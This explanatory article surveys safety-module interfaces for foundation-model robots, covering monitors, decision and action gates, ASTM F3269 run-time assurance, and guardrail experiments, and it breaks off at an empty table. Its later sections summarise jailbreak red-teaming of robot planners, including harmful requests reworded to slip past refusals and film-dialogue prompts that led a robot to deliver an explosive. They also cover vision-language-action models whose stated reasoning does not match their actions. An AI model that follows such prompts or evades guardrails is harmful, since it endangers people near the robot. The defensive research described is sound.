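# Standard interfaces for safety modules in robots that run on foundation models

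## Safety modules, interfaces and robots that run on foundation models

A safety module is a separate part of a robot that monitors or limits what the robot's control software does. On a factory arm that does one job, the module's task is narrow, such as stopping the arm when someone steps into its workspace. The task is wider on robots that run on foundation models, which are large models that developers pretrain on broad data and use for many purposes. Such a robot takes instructions in ordinary language and works in rooms nobody prepared for it, so nobody can list all its hazards in advance.

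Developers mostly build new safety modules for each of these robots. With a common interface (agreed connection points, message formats, timing and commands), a module from one maker could work on another maker's robot. As of December 2026, no standard covers the whole interface, though standards bodies are preparing related work.

### Where a foundation model sits in a robot

The autonomy stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data and instructions into motor commands. In the classical arrangement, perception software turns camera images and depth readings into objects with positions, planning software picks a sequence of steps, and control software turns each step into motor commands many times a second. A foundation model can take over any of these jobs. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues,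 2026) describes how each arrangement works and how it fails.

A robot that uses a foundation model for perception is not limited to a fixed list of objects. A warehouse robot can look for a glass jar even if nobody trained it on jars, while ordinary software handles planning and control. If the model mistakes a glass container for a plastic one, the gripper may close too hard.

In planning, a language model arranges the robot's existing skills into a sequence. With one skill for moving to a place and another for grabbing an object, it can turn a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen into an ordered list of skill calls. The plan may rest on a false assumption, such as that a drawer is open, or it may have the robot set a hot pan down on wood. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a current planner from Google DeepMind that orchestrates the steps while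 lower-level models control the movements.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes one popular recipe. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text. They reassign its least-used tokens to represent movements (tokens are the units the model reads and writes). Then they train it further on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, paired with the camera images and a description of the task in words. Other designs add a separate network to produce the actions. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. A VLA exposes few intermediate results, so when the arm goes wrong, an engineer can hardly tell whether the model misread the scene or read it correctly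 and produced a bad movement.

### Monitors, decision gates and action gates

A monitor is a safety module that assesses risk and reports it, without acting on the robot. It may compare the objects a perception model has found with depth sensor readings, or run a second foundation model over a plan to look for mistakes. A decision gate approves a plan, rejects it or sends it back before the robot carries it out. An action gate limits or changes motor commands just before the robot carries them out, for instance by slowing the wheels or bending the arm's path away from a person. Kim and colleagues put both gates behind a layer of monitors and call the whole assembly a guardrail.

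These modules run at very different speeds. A hypothetical kitchen robot with wheels and two arms can serve as an example. A VLA controls the robot, which also has a monitor built on a vision-language model and an action gate in front of the motors.

| Property of the invented kitchen robot | Value | Consequence at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.5 m | It sweeps a strip 0.5 m wide as it drives |
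| Speed | 0.8 m/s | |
| Braking | 2 m/s² | It comes to rest in 0.4 s, over 0.16 m |
| Delay between sensing a person and the start of braking | 0.1 s | It rolls on for 0.08 m before it slows |
| VLA output | chunks of 50 actions at 50 Hz | One chunk lasts 1 s and can cover 0.8 m |
| Monitor's answer | after 1.5 s | The robot has moved 1.2 m by then |
| Action gate | 100 Hz | One check every 10 ms, or every 8 mm |

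The robot's stopping distance is the distance it covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, this is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, here 0.08 m + 0.16 m = 0.24 m. An action gate that checks every 10 ms can work with such distances. The monitor is too slow, because by the time its answer arrives, the VLA has finished the chunk that was running when the camera took the picture and is halfway through another. However, the monitor can recognise that the pot on the stove is about to boil over, which a gate that deals only in distances and forces cannot do.

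### When formats match and meanings do not

Makers can agree on the exact format of the messages their modules exchange and still interpret them differently, so they also need shared semantics, an agreed meaning for those messages.

Suppose two companies sell monitors for the kitchen robot, and both monitors send a number between 0 and 1 in a field named "risk". The first company's number is the probability that the robot will touch a person within the next two seconds. The second company's number measures how much the current scene differs from the training images, from 0 for familiar to 1 for wholly strange. The robot's owner starts with the second monitor. A cluttered kitchen often scores 0.5 when nothing is wrong, so the owner sets the action gate to slow the robot only above 0.8. Later the owner switches to the first monitor. It sends a well-formed message with a risk of 0.6, which now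 means that contact with a person is more likely than not. No software raises an error, and the gate lets the robot continue at 0.8 m/s.

The example is invented, but it shows that even for one number, a standard would have to specify which event the number refers to, over what period, and whether it is a probability at all. Kim and colleagues also object that single scores discard information about where in the room the risk is.

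Information that a module's buyer needs but that its messages don't carry belongs in a module description, a machine-readable datasheet that states what the module does, needs, assumes and guarantees. Each guarantee has operating conditions, the range of places, tasks, speeds and people for which it holds. A monitor tuned for adults in a restaurant kitchen may be useless in a flat with a toddler. When a module commands the robot to enter a safe state, a condition in which the robot does no harm, the module and the robot must share a definition of that state. Standing still is usually safe, but not when the robot is holding a hot pan over somebody's arm.

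### Three kinds of safety

The modules a robot needs depend on the hazards, which Kim and colleagues group under action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety. Each category includes hazards that checks for the other two would miss.

Action safety means keeping the robot's physical execution within well-defined constraints, so that it avoids collisions, respects its joint limits and keeps its forces moderate. Suppose someone tells a VLA-driven arm to pick up a red cup from a cluttered table that also has a glass vase on it. Each command looks reasonable on its own, but small errors add up and the arm drifts towards the vase. A check on the instruction misses the problem because there is nothing wrong with fetching a cup, and a check on what people expect misses it because the person at the table asked for the cup and sees the arm going for it.

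Decision safety concerns whether the behaviour is appropriate, given general knowledge and the meaning of the task. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. An action gate that guards only against collisions and excessive force would still allow this, since the arm hits nothing and presses on nothing. Human-centred checks can also fail if a child asked the robot to put the toy there, because the robot is doing what its user wants in a way the user can predict.

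Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over sustained interaction, so that physical, cognitive and social risks stay acceptable. Kim and colleagues describe the failures as mismatched expectations and badly calibrated trust. For example, a kitchen robot might pass behind the cook for weeks, then one day take a shorter route in front of her. Even if it has a sensible errand and keeps to the permitted speed and distance, it could startle her while she is holding a pot of boiling water.

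Kim and colleagues support the division with examples. They ran no experiment to show that the three kinds cover every hazard, and the kinds overlap, since a scald is a physical injury whichever check should have prevented it. The division is useful to interface designers because the checks need different expertise. Keeping an arm from hitting a vase takes control theory. Judging whether a toy belongs on a stove takes broad knowledge, which today mostly comes from another foundation model, and tracking what a cook has come to expect takes models of human intent and trust. A robot maker that is good at one of these may well want to buy the others from suppliers.

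### Robot by robot, and the call for something better

Safety modules are hard to buy in at present. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards around the company's Gemini Robotics models, which are layered because no single safeguard is a perfect barrier. The company designed the models to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but it warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It has not tested the models on every make of robot, and it holds whoever runs them responsible for safe use. Anyone who puts such a model on a new robot therefore has to work out which protections still hold.

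The models themselves move between robots much more easily. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), published in July, reports that the version that runs on the robot's own computer adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. By November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) had announced a more capable successor. One developer's pages cannot establish what the whole industry does, but they do show that a customer can have the model working on a new robot the same day, while the safety work for that robot still has to be done.

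Kim and colleagues end their paper by calling for this gap to be filled. They want a broader supply of safety modules, each aimed at particular failures, and they write that modules meant for reuse across platforms and tasks "should expose clear interfaces and semantics". They also want designers to specify what safety information a module produces, in what form, and how it flows through the autonomy stack in both directions, so that a planner can learn to stop proposing what the gates will reject. They don't define a message format or set deadlines, and they leave open who should.

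### How many robots, and where

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that most robots at work today belong to an older generation of single-purpose machines. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, put the number of industrial robots in operation in 2025 at 5 million (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). By its figures, almost 250,000 professional service robots and 34.2 million consumer service robots were sold that year (reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Only about 7,000 of these were full-size humanoids for commercial and professional work. Many humanoids still need a remote human operator, and IFR lists safety standards among the obstacles to their wider use.

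Humanoids matter more here than their numbers suggest, because their makers want one machine to do many jobs among people. Shipments are rising fast. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint includes kinds of humanoid that IFR leaves out, so the difference between its 38,000 and IFR's 7,000 doesn't measure growth. Trackers also disagree about the same period. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a worldwide count of 19,100, Counterpoint's worldwide count of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000 for the whole year, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Counterpoint's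 count would have to rise by some 44,000 in the last quarter to reach that total, almost three times the third-quarter figure, so the projection looks high unless it includes more kinds of machine.

How the robots are used is as relevant as how many there are. In the first half of 2026, over 60% of humanoids went into entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data, according to the Counterpoint figures in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Guiding visitors and serving in shops took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. Eastmoney reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, where the people nearby have had no safety training and did not choose to work with a robot. Homes may follow, as the Physical AI Safety Institute counts at least two companies that promised to deliver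 robots to homes in 2026, in a field that has raised more than $18.7 billion.

All these counts sort robots by shape and use rather than software, so the number that run on foundation models remains uncertain. The reliability of these models is a little clearer. The institute puts typical success rates in published research at around 80 to 90% of tasks under controlled conditions. Rachman and colleagues calculate that even a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

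## Choosing the points where safety modules connect

A company can sell one safety module for many robots only if those robots let it connect at the same places. Kim and colleagues draw their guardrail as monitors and gates alongside the autonomy stack. The arrows in their diagram suggest five connection points: from perception to a monitor, from the plan to the decision gate, from motor commands to the action gate, from the monitors to the gates, and from the gates back to the planner.

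### Five candidate connection points

A monitor connected to the robot's perception receives the objects the robot has found, their positions and some measure of confidence. It can compare these with a second sensor or with earlier camera frames. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want a component that reports a pedestrian to also supply its evidence, the place and time for which the report holds, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. When those conditions fail, it should report "unknown". Object lists are similar across robots and later checks depend on them, so there is a good case for a standard here. A VLA, however, produces no object list, so the monitor has to run its own perception on the camera images. This doesn't show how the VLA has interpreted the scene. For example,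 the monitor may identify a jar as glass but give no warning that the VLA is about to grip it as if it were plastic.

The plan shows which skills the robot will use, on which objects and in what order, before anything moves. *GARV* (2026) lists several research systems that connect here, including the Safety Chip and RoboGuard. The Safety Chip filters out actions that break rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must or must not happen over time. RoboGuard checks each proposed call to the robot's skills against safety rules tied to a map of its surroundings. Only a module connected here can stop the soft toy from going on the stove before the arm starts moving, and the robot can usually wait a second or two for a slow module at this stage. But makers divide and name skills differently, so a standard for this connection would also need a shared vocabulary of skills.

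The connection from motor commands to the action gate is the easiest to standardise, because every robot has motor commands, whatever software produced them, and all makers already use the same units for joint angles, speeds and forces. Ando (2026), in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, proposes an "Action Proposal Contract" at a similar point, in an architecture that keeps safety authority separate from the model. This connection is sometimes the only one available. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, could not attach their own safety gates to either of the two commercial internet-based robot control services they tested, because the services return only actions and customers cannot modify the software around the model.

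Products from different makers are most likely to meet at the connection from monitors to gates. An agreed format would reduce the number of adapters needed to connect six monitors to four gates from 24 to ten, one for each product. The monitor sends the gate a judgement about risk, and the form of that judgement determines how finely the gate can react. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the monitor sends only "hot object near child", the gate can do little except stop the robot. If it sends a keep-out region around the child, the action gate can steer the robot around that region. The region has a radius of 1.0 m because of the heat, instead of the 0.3 m that would be enough for a collision.

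A gate can send the planner its reason for rejecting a proposal. The checker in *GARV* returns either a certificate, valid for its model of the world, or a route that breaks the safety rule, which shows the planner what to avoid. Zhu and colleagues have the planner try again from new camera images. When their gate rejected a route that carried a cup of water over a laptop, the planner found a detour. A VLA that runs alone has no planner to receive such a message, but the gate can request another action chunk from the VLA or switch to a fallback, such as slowly retracting the arm.

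### When a VLA gives no plan

Kim and colleagues accept that a VLA without a plan bypasses the decision gate, which leaves the action gate as the main safeguard. This loss is serious because a safe action and a harmful one can involve the same motion, and an action gate that checks only motion would pass both. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

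Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act, but a decision gate that checks only this text can approve a plan that the robot then fails to carry out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) reports that on familiar tasks, its model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from actions that did not follow them. In one case, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm took the cream cheese. The paper's method draws several candidate action sequences from the model, predicts the outcome of each in simulation, and has a vision-language model pick the one that matches the text. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that recombine learned skills, but using it in a home kitchen would require a simulation of that kitchen.

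Driving models show a similar gap. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 driving scenes to compare a model before and after further training. After training, the model often predicted better trajectories even where its stated reasoning had not improved or had got worse. They also built a critic that looks for contradictions between the scene, the reasoning and the action. It catches some unfaithful reasoning, but they point out that consistent reasoning text does not prove the model used it to choose the action.

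Even a more explicit plan may have almost no effect on what the robot does. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a two-stage VLA in which the upper stage outputs waypoints (target joint positions, each with a gripper command) and the lower stage turns them into movement. The paper measures a waypoint's effect by altering it and comparing the resulting change in the robot's actions with the change that the model's own randomness produces. An interface standard could use the same test and allow a supplier to offer a plan to the decision gate only after showing that changing the plan changes the motion.

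Zhu and colleagues use two checks that need no plan. One screens the user's instruction, together with the camera images, before the robot starts. The other pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours, because these operations may be impossible to undo. This second check currently covers only those two operations, so it does not catch other hazards in the middle of a long skill. Some developers bring back a planner instead. The same paper describes a system from the robotics company Galbot in which a VLA proposes action chunks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts or corrects them.

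If a standard could specify only one connection, it should be the one from commands to the action gate, because every robot has it. The connection for plans fits better in a profile for robots with a planner. A robot without a planner would then have to declare that nothing checks its decisions before it moves, unless it offers a substitute such as the pause before pouring.

### Run-time assurance in ASTM F3269

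Aviation already has a published architecture for surrounding an unproven function with trusted parts, in ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The standard covers what it calls complex functions, meaning any that their makers did not develop under accepted aerospace methods, including machine learning. Aircraft makers normally show before flight that each component is fit for its purpose. With run-time assurance, trusted parts monitor the complex function in operation and take over when needed.

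The standard divides everything into assured and unassured. A part or a piece of data is assured when sufficient evidence shows that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. The trusted parts may not directly use anything unassured. They work in this order:

1. The input manager checks incoming data. It drops or marks impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and then tests whether independent measurements agree with a known model of behaviour. On the kitchen robot, for example, it could notice that the wheels report a standstill while the laser scanner shows the walls moving past.
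2. The safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the behaviour of the whole machine, or both. It works with two limits. Crossing the outer one, the predefined bounds, means that the system has failed. The inner one, the trigger threshold, tells the monitor when to act. If the outer limit for the kitchen robot is touching a person, the trigger threshold at full speed must be at least 0.24 m away, the robot's stopping distance.
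3. When the machine crosses the trigger threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function and informs the switch. The switch takes orders only from the monitor and always passes on exactly one source of commands.
4. The recovery function, which uses only assured data, keeps the machine within the outer limit. The monitor may return control to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

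An appendix to the standard applies this to a US Air Force F-16 system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, with the pilot as the unassured function.

ASTM names eight interfaces between these parts. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented kitchen robot.

| Interface | Runs from and to | On the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assured external data | Rest of the machine to input manager | Distances from a certified laser scanner |
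| Unassured external data | Rest of the machine to input manager | Camera images |
| Complex function output | Complex function to switch, and to input manager if the monitor watches it directly | The VLA's action chunks |
| Safety monitor inputs | Input manager to safety monitor | Checked distances and speed |
| Recovery function inputs | Input manager to recovery function | Checked speed and arm position |
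| Source selection | Safety monitor to switch | "VLA", "brake" or "set down" |
| Recovery function output | Recovery function to switch | Braking commands |
| Output of the whole system | Switch to rest of the machine | The only commands the motors receive |

The designer also has to work out where this protection exists. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, who worked on the 2021 revision, state two conditions for every operating point of the complex function. A monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour there and trigger a suitable recovery function, and a recovery function must be available that can keep the machine safe. In the notation of the standard, if monitor *j* works over the set of operating points *D*(M*j*) and recovery function *i* over the set *D*(RF*i*), the coverage is

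*D*(RTA) = (*D*(RF1) ∪ *D*(RF2) ∪ …) ∩ (*D*(M1) ∪ *D*(M2) ∪ …)

Here ∪ joins sets, and ∩ keeps only the points in both sets. Where there is a gap, the designer must add a monitor or recovery function, or forbid the machine to operate there.

Suppose the kitchen robot's only recovery function is braking, and at a blind corner its scanner first detects a person standing 0.2 m ahead. At 0.8 m/s the robot needs 0.24 m to stop, so this operating point is outside the coverage. At 0.6 m/s it needs 0.06 m + 0.09 m = 0.15 m, so the point is inside. If the robot is holding a hot pan over somebody's arm, braking doesn't lead to a safe state at any speed, so the robot needs a second recovery function that moves the pan away and sets it down. It also needs a monitor that can detect that the pan is hot.

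Nagarajan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, a name Seto and others used in 1998 for a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. In 2001 Sha described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". A simple controller with strong evidence behind it protects the system from a controller that performs better but lacks such evidence. A 2013 study for the US Air Force applied the name run-time assurance, and ASTM published the first edition of its standard in 2017. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex for machines with foundation models because it separates capability from authority. The model can propose any command, but its commands reach the motors only while the monitored safety conditions hold.

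### The two-layer guardrail

Kim and colleagues, in a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, consider robots that work among people and use foundation models throughout their software. Monitors form one layer, and a decision gate and an action gate form the other. When the decision gate rejects a plan, it can also send the user a question. The action gate changes commands only as much as needed to keep the robot within its limits.

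The design must also be non-bypassable, meaning that plans and commands can reach the motors only through the guardrail. If the robot's maker leaves a second route to the motors, perhaps for a service tool or a remote operator, even a perfect action gate cannot protect anyone from commands sent that way.

External modularity keeps the guardrail independent of the models it checks. It should not share parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with them, and should share as little training data as possible, so that it is less likely to make the same mistakes. Internal modularity divides the guardrail into parts with separate responsibilities and explicit interfaces. An engineer can then replace the part that judges plans without changing the part that keeps the arm away from people.

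The two-layer guardrail's action gate does roughly the same job as the ASTM standard's switch and recovery function, but it can modify a command, whereas the switch can only replace it. The ASTM standard has no equivalent of the decision gate, and none of its eight interfaces returns an explanation of a rejection to the complex function. It does have an input manager and a method for calculating coverage, which the guardrail lacks. An interface for robots could combine the guardrail's gates and feedback with the standard's treatment of data and coverage.

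### Which jobs are left for an unproven monitor

ASTM's assurance requirement is harder to meet when the monitor is itself a foundation model. ASTM requires designers to develop the trusted parts to the assurance level set by a safety assessment, and advises them to base that level on the hazard that a failure of the complex function would create. Nagarajan and colleagues say the trusted parts need the same assurance level as the function they bound. So if a failure of the vision-language-action (VLA) model could kill someone, its monitor needs the evidence appropriate to a part whose failure could be fatal. Designers cannot yet supply that evidence for a monitor built on a foundation model. Kim and colleagues still allow such monitors, but acknowledge that models from different developers may share training data and design choices and therefore fail together.

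Zhu and colleagues had general-purpose foundation models control a robot arm through hazardous tasks, such as moving a cup past a laptop, with and without three gates. Each gate uses a fast model to score how safe a step looks and allows the step if the score is above a threshold. They call one of the three an action gate, but it approves or rejects whole steps, so in the terms used here all three are decision gates. In 276 simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra caused harm 11% of the time without the gates and never with them. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the rate fell only from 9% to 6%. If the runs were independent, zero harm in 276 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The planner also received the same written safety policy as the gates, so without runs that test the policy and the gates separately, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gates.

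A monitor that nobody may rely on can still send messages into the system as unassured data. The input manager can check that a warning is recent and well formed, but it can't use physical laws to test a claim that a child is about to reach for a pot. The trusted parts must therefore keep the robot within its limits whatever the monitor sends, even if it sends nothing. If they do, the monitor can make the robot more careful. Zheng and colleagues suggest that as uncertainty rises, the system could tighten the permitted conditions, block single actions and finally hand control to the safe controller, without treating the uncertainty estimate as a guarantee.

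Even a request for more caution can do harm. A monitor that halts the kitchen robot while it holds the pan over someone's arm makes things worse, so every command the monitor can trigger must itself lie within the coverage. Permission to lift a restriction needs even more care. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) shows one way to grant it. A neural network guided an aircraft along a taxiway, while monitors based on satellite positioning, conventional computer vision and inertial sensors could slow or stop the aircraft. Another monitor checked whether the network's camera images resembled its training data, and could help the aircraft resume after such an intervention. This monitor never had to protect the aircraft alone, because the others kept checking the aircraft's position.

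The remaining hazards are those that only a foundation model can recognise. Cofer asked whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned part they guard. They can for the distance to a person, and the right sensor sometimes makes it possible for other hazards. An infrared thermometer, for example, can detect a hot pan without identifying it as a pan. But no simple sensor detects that a toy does not belong on a stove. Under the ASTM rules, a task that depends on detecting this lies outside the coverage, and the robot may not do it. A foundation-model monitor may well prevent some accidents, but a maker who allows the task because of that monitor no longer follows the standard and needs another argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

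### Safety built into the model, and other rivals

Some researchers would build safety into the model itself. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, reports a gradual shift from checks after the fact to constraints in the model's training and reasoning. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) calls for robots that limit their own force and energy as they move. SafeVLA, a method described in *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), trains a VLA to perform well subject to explicit safety constraints. This approach is attractive because a model that has learned a limit can plan around it, while a gate can only refuse or correct. If a VLA gives no plan, training may also be the only way to influence its decision before the arm moves. Results from Zhu and colleagues lend this approach some support. In simulation, their gate stopped about half of the unsafe instructions,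 and the planner, which had been given the safety policy, refused the rest.

Kim and colleagues reply that when the model misjudges something new, training puts no barrier between the bad decision and the motors. Built-in safety also has to be shown again for each new version of the model, and new versions can follow within months. The ASTM standard is meant to let makers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which only works if the safety evidence rests mainly on the parts around that function. Advocates of built-in safety largely accept this case against relying on training alone. *Embodied Robot Manipulation* itself predicts that practical systems will combine learned models with classical methods.

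Another proposal keeps safety outside the controlling model but puts all of it into a single learned safety model. The danger of a hot pan near a child depends on distance, heat and how children behave, and one model could assess all three together without passing simplified messages between modules. Kim and colleagues object that real-world data contain few catastrophes, so the model would have the fewest training examples of the most serious events. Speed is also a problem. The general-purpose model that Zhu and colleagues first tried as the judge in their gates took about 20 seconds per call, and a task needed ten calls or more. The faster models they adopted reason less well, and some of the remaining harm came from unstable motion, with arms striking the table, rather than from bad judgement.

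*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. A large controller condenses images and language into a short list of numbers. A small safety module combines these numbers with simple signals, such as distances from a laser scanner, and produces the final action. The module's small size makes it easier to verify. The list of numbers makes a common interface difficult, because one company's module cannot interpret the numbers that another company's controller has learned to produce.

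Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue for layers of guardrails that take account of context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) sets out their three lines of defence: explicit written rules for the model, checkpoints at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety. They distrust any single safeguard because attackers have defeated such safeguards before. In one case, instructions written as film dialogue caused the language model controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. Their view allows for both trained-in safety and separate modules. Of the three rival views, it is the easiest to reconcile with a common interface, which the checkpoints would use.

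Its weakness is that it assumes the layers fail at different times. If two layers each miss 10% of unsafe actions independently, 1% get through, but if they miss the same ones, 10% get through, as they would with a single layer. The film dialogue that misleads a planner could also mislead a checkpoint built on a similar model. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, the planner is given the same policy that the gates enforce. This reduces rejections, but every layer may miss a hazard that the policy omits. A robot maker who buys a checkpoint therefore needs to know which model it runs on, and preferably what data that model was trained on.

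## Checking that one module can serve different robots and models

A robot maker who buys a safety module needs it to work on a robot that the module's developer never tried. Few published experiments test this. Most measure how much harm one module prevents on one robot with one or two models. Several developers call their modules "plug-and-play" or "model-agnostic" because the design does not depend on a particular model. It is plausible that such a module would transfer to another robot or model, but the buyer still doesn't know how much work the transfer would take or whether the module would still protect people.

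### Checkers for plans and conversations

RoboGuard, a decision gate for robots directed by language models, receives its description of the robot as text. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules (respect privacy, hurt nobody, stay out of hazardous areas) and a list of the robot's skills as function signatures, such as "goto" with a destination. While the robot works, it also sends RoboGuard a map of regions, objects and the routes between them. A language model that never sees the user's instructions turns the general rules into specific ones for this map. For example, when a person appears on the map, it adds a rule against driving into that person. Conventional software then checks the planner's plan against the specific rules and replaces it if it breaks one.

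The test robot was a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle, with a planner built on GPT-4o. The researchers sent it harmful requests, some of them reworded to get past the planner's own refusals. In simulation, the most effective rewording produced unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and RoboGuard still allowed every safe task. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. On the real robot, none of the 35 harmful requests succeeded, but a true rate of several per cent could easily produce no successes in so few attempts.

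Ravichandran and colleagues infer from RoboGuard's design that it works with any planner, but they tested it with only one. The checker also ran on the same language model as the planner, so it lacked the independence that Kim and colleagues ask for. Someone could write the new skill signatures for the invented kitchen robot in an afternoon. The map would take longer because, besides objects and routes, it would have to record details such as which burner is on.

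*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the Grounded Observer framework, which offers evidence about moving a safety module between uses rather than between robots. A base model proposes what to do next, and an observer model checks the proposal against constraints that developers write separately. The observer can block the proposal, ask for another or redirect the interaction. The researchers used the framework for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. Developers can swap the constraints without retraining the base model, but the three settings needed different kinds of supervision. For small talk the observer applied soft constraints, while in schools it supervised whole activities in a hierarchy. The observer also has to follow the interaction over time, because a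 conversation can become harmful through a series of steps that are each acceptable. It therefore would not work on a robot that sends it only the latest proposal.

### Filters for arm movements

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe AEGIS, an action gate between a VLA and a robot arm. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to get in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The software encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, then changes the VLA's command only as much as needed to keep the ellipsoids apart.

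The main experiment used a simulated Franka Panda arm controlled by π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, in 1,600 episodes of household tasks with obstacles. With AEGIS, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Most of the remaining collisions came from perception errors, such as picking the wrong obstacle. Some involved the upper parts of the arm, which AEGIS does not protect.

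Hu and colleagues fitted the filter only to π0.5 and ran another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, without it as a comparison. They also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm, but with a version of π0.5 trained on data from the same hardware, so they didn't test a new model or make of arm. One of their observations suggests that matching formats would not be enough to transfer the filter. When AEGIS steered around obstacles, it sometimes moved the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the VLA then behaved erratically. Another VLA may handle such detours better or worse, and a buyer can find out only by testing it with the filter.

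*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing that one filter can serve different sources of commands. Its filter prevents collisions and enforces rules that a language model derives from a list of the objects in the scene, such as not carrying a cup of water above a laptop. On one Franka FR3 arm, the filter handled commands from human operators and from policies the researchers had trained for five kitchen tasks. This worked because the software converts commands from either source to joint velocities before they reach the filter.

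When operators carried the cup near a laptop and books, they broke a constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter, in 42% with a filter that prevented only collisions, and in none with the full filter. The system had derived these constraints itself, so the figures don't show whether it had the right ones. In a separate test, the language model found 99% of the necessary constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. The researchers had adjusted the prompt on the test set until they were satisfied, so the results may be worse in a new kitchen.

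AEGIS looks for obstacles only once, at the start of a task, because a vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay with a filter called KNOWS, which uses the VLA's own attention. An attention head is a part of the network that determines how much each patch of the image affects the output. In the VLA π0.5, one head reliably picks out the object the hand is moving towards. KNOWS treats everything else as an obstacle and tracks the obstacles' positions at every step.

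Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a simplified stand-in for AEGIS that fixes the obstacle's position at the start. With moving obstacles, the stand-in had collisions in an average of 71% of episodes and KNOWS in 27%. With still obstacles, the figures were 21% and 27%. KNOWS both reads the attention head and updates the obstacle positions, so much of its advantage with moving obstacles may come from the updates, which need no access to the model. Park and colleagues describe the filter as model-agnostic, but they chose the head by recording π0.5 over four runs, so anyone using another VLA would have to search for a suitable head again.

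### Failure detectors on a new model

A failure detector warns when a VLA is about to fail at its task. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a small neural network that takes the VLA's last internal layer as input and outputs one score. *SAFE* trained versions for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on successful and failed runs, then tested them on tasks not in the training data. It measured the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which is 50% for guessing. In simulation, the better of two designs averaged 78% on the new tasks. On a real Franka arm, neither SAFE nor any rival method got above 64%.

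None of these detectors was transferred from one VLA to another. Two of the simulated robots ran separately trained copies of the same VLA design, but the copies had different internal features, so the developers had to train a detector for each.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test such moves in *Tri-Info*. Their detector tracks how varied the robot's actions are, how well each action follows from the one before, and how closely the actions match the observed changes in the scene. They compared it with SAFE and with GRU-STAC, which checks whether successive action chunks agree. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that a detector flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.50.

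| What changed after training | Tri-Info | SAFE | GRU-STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
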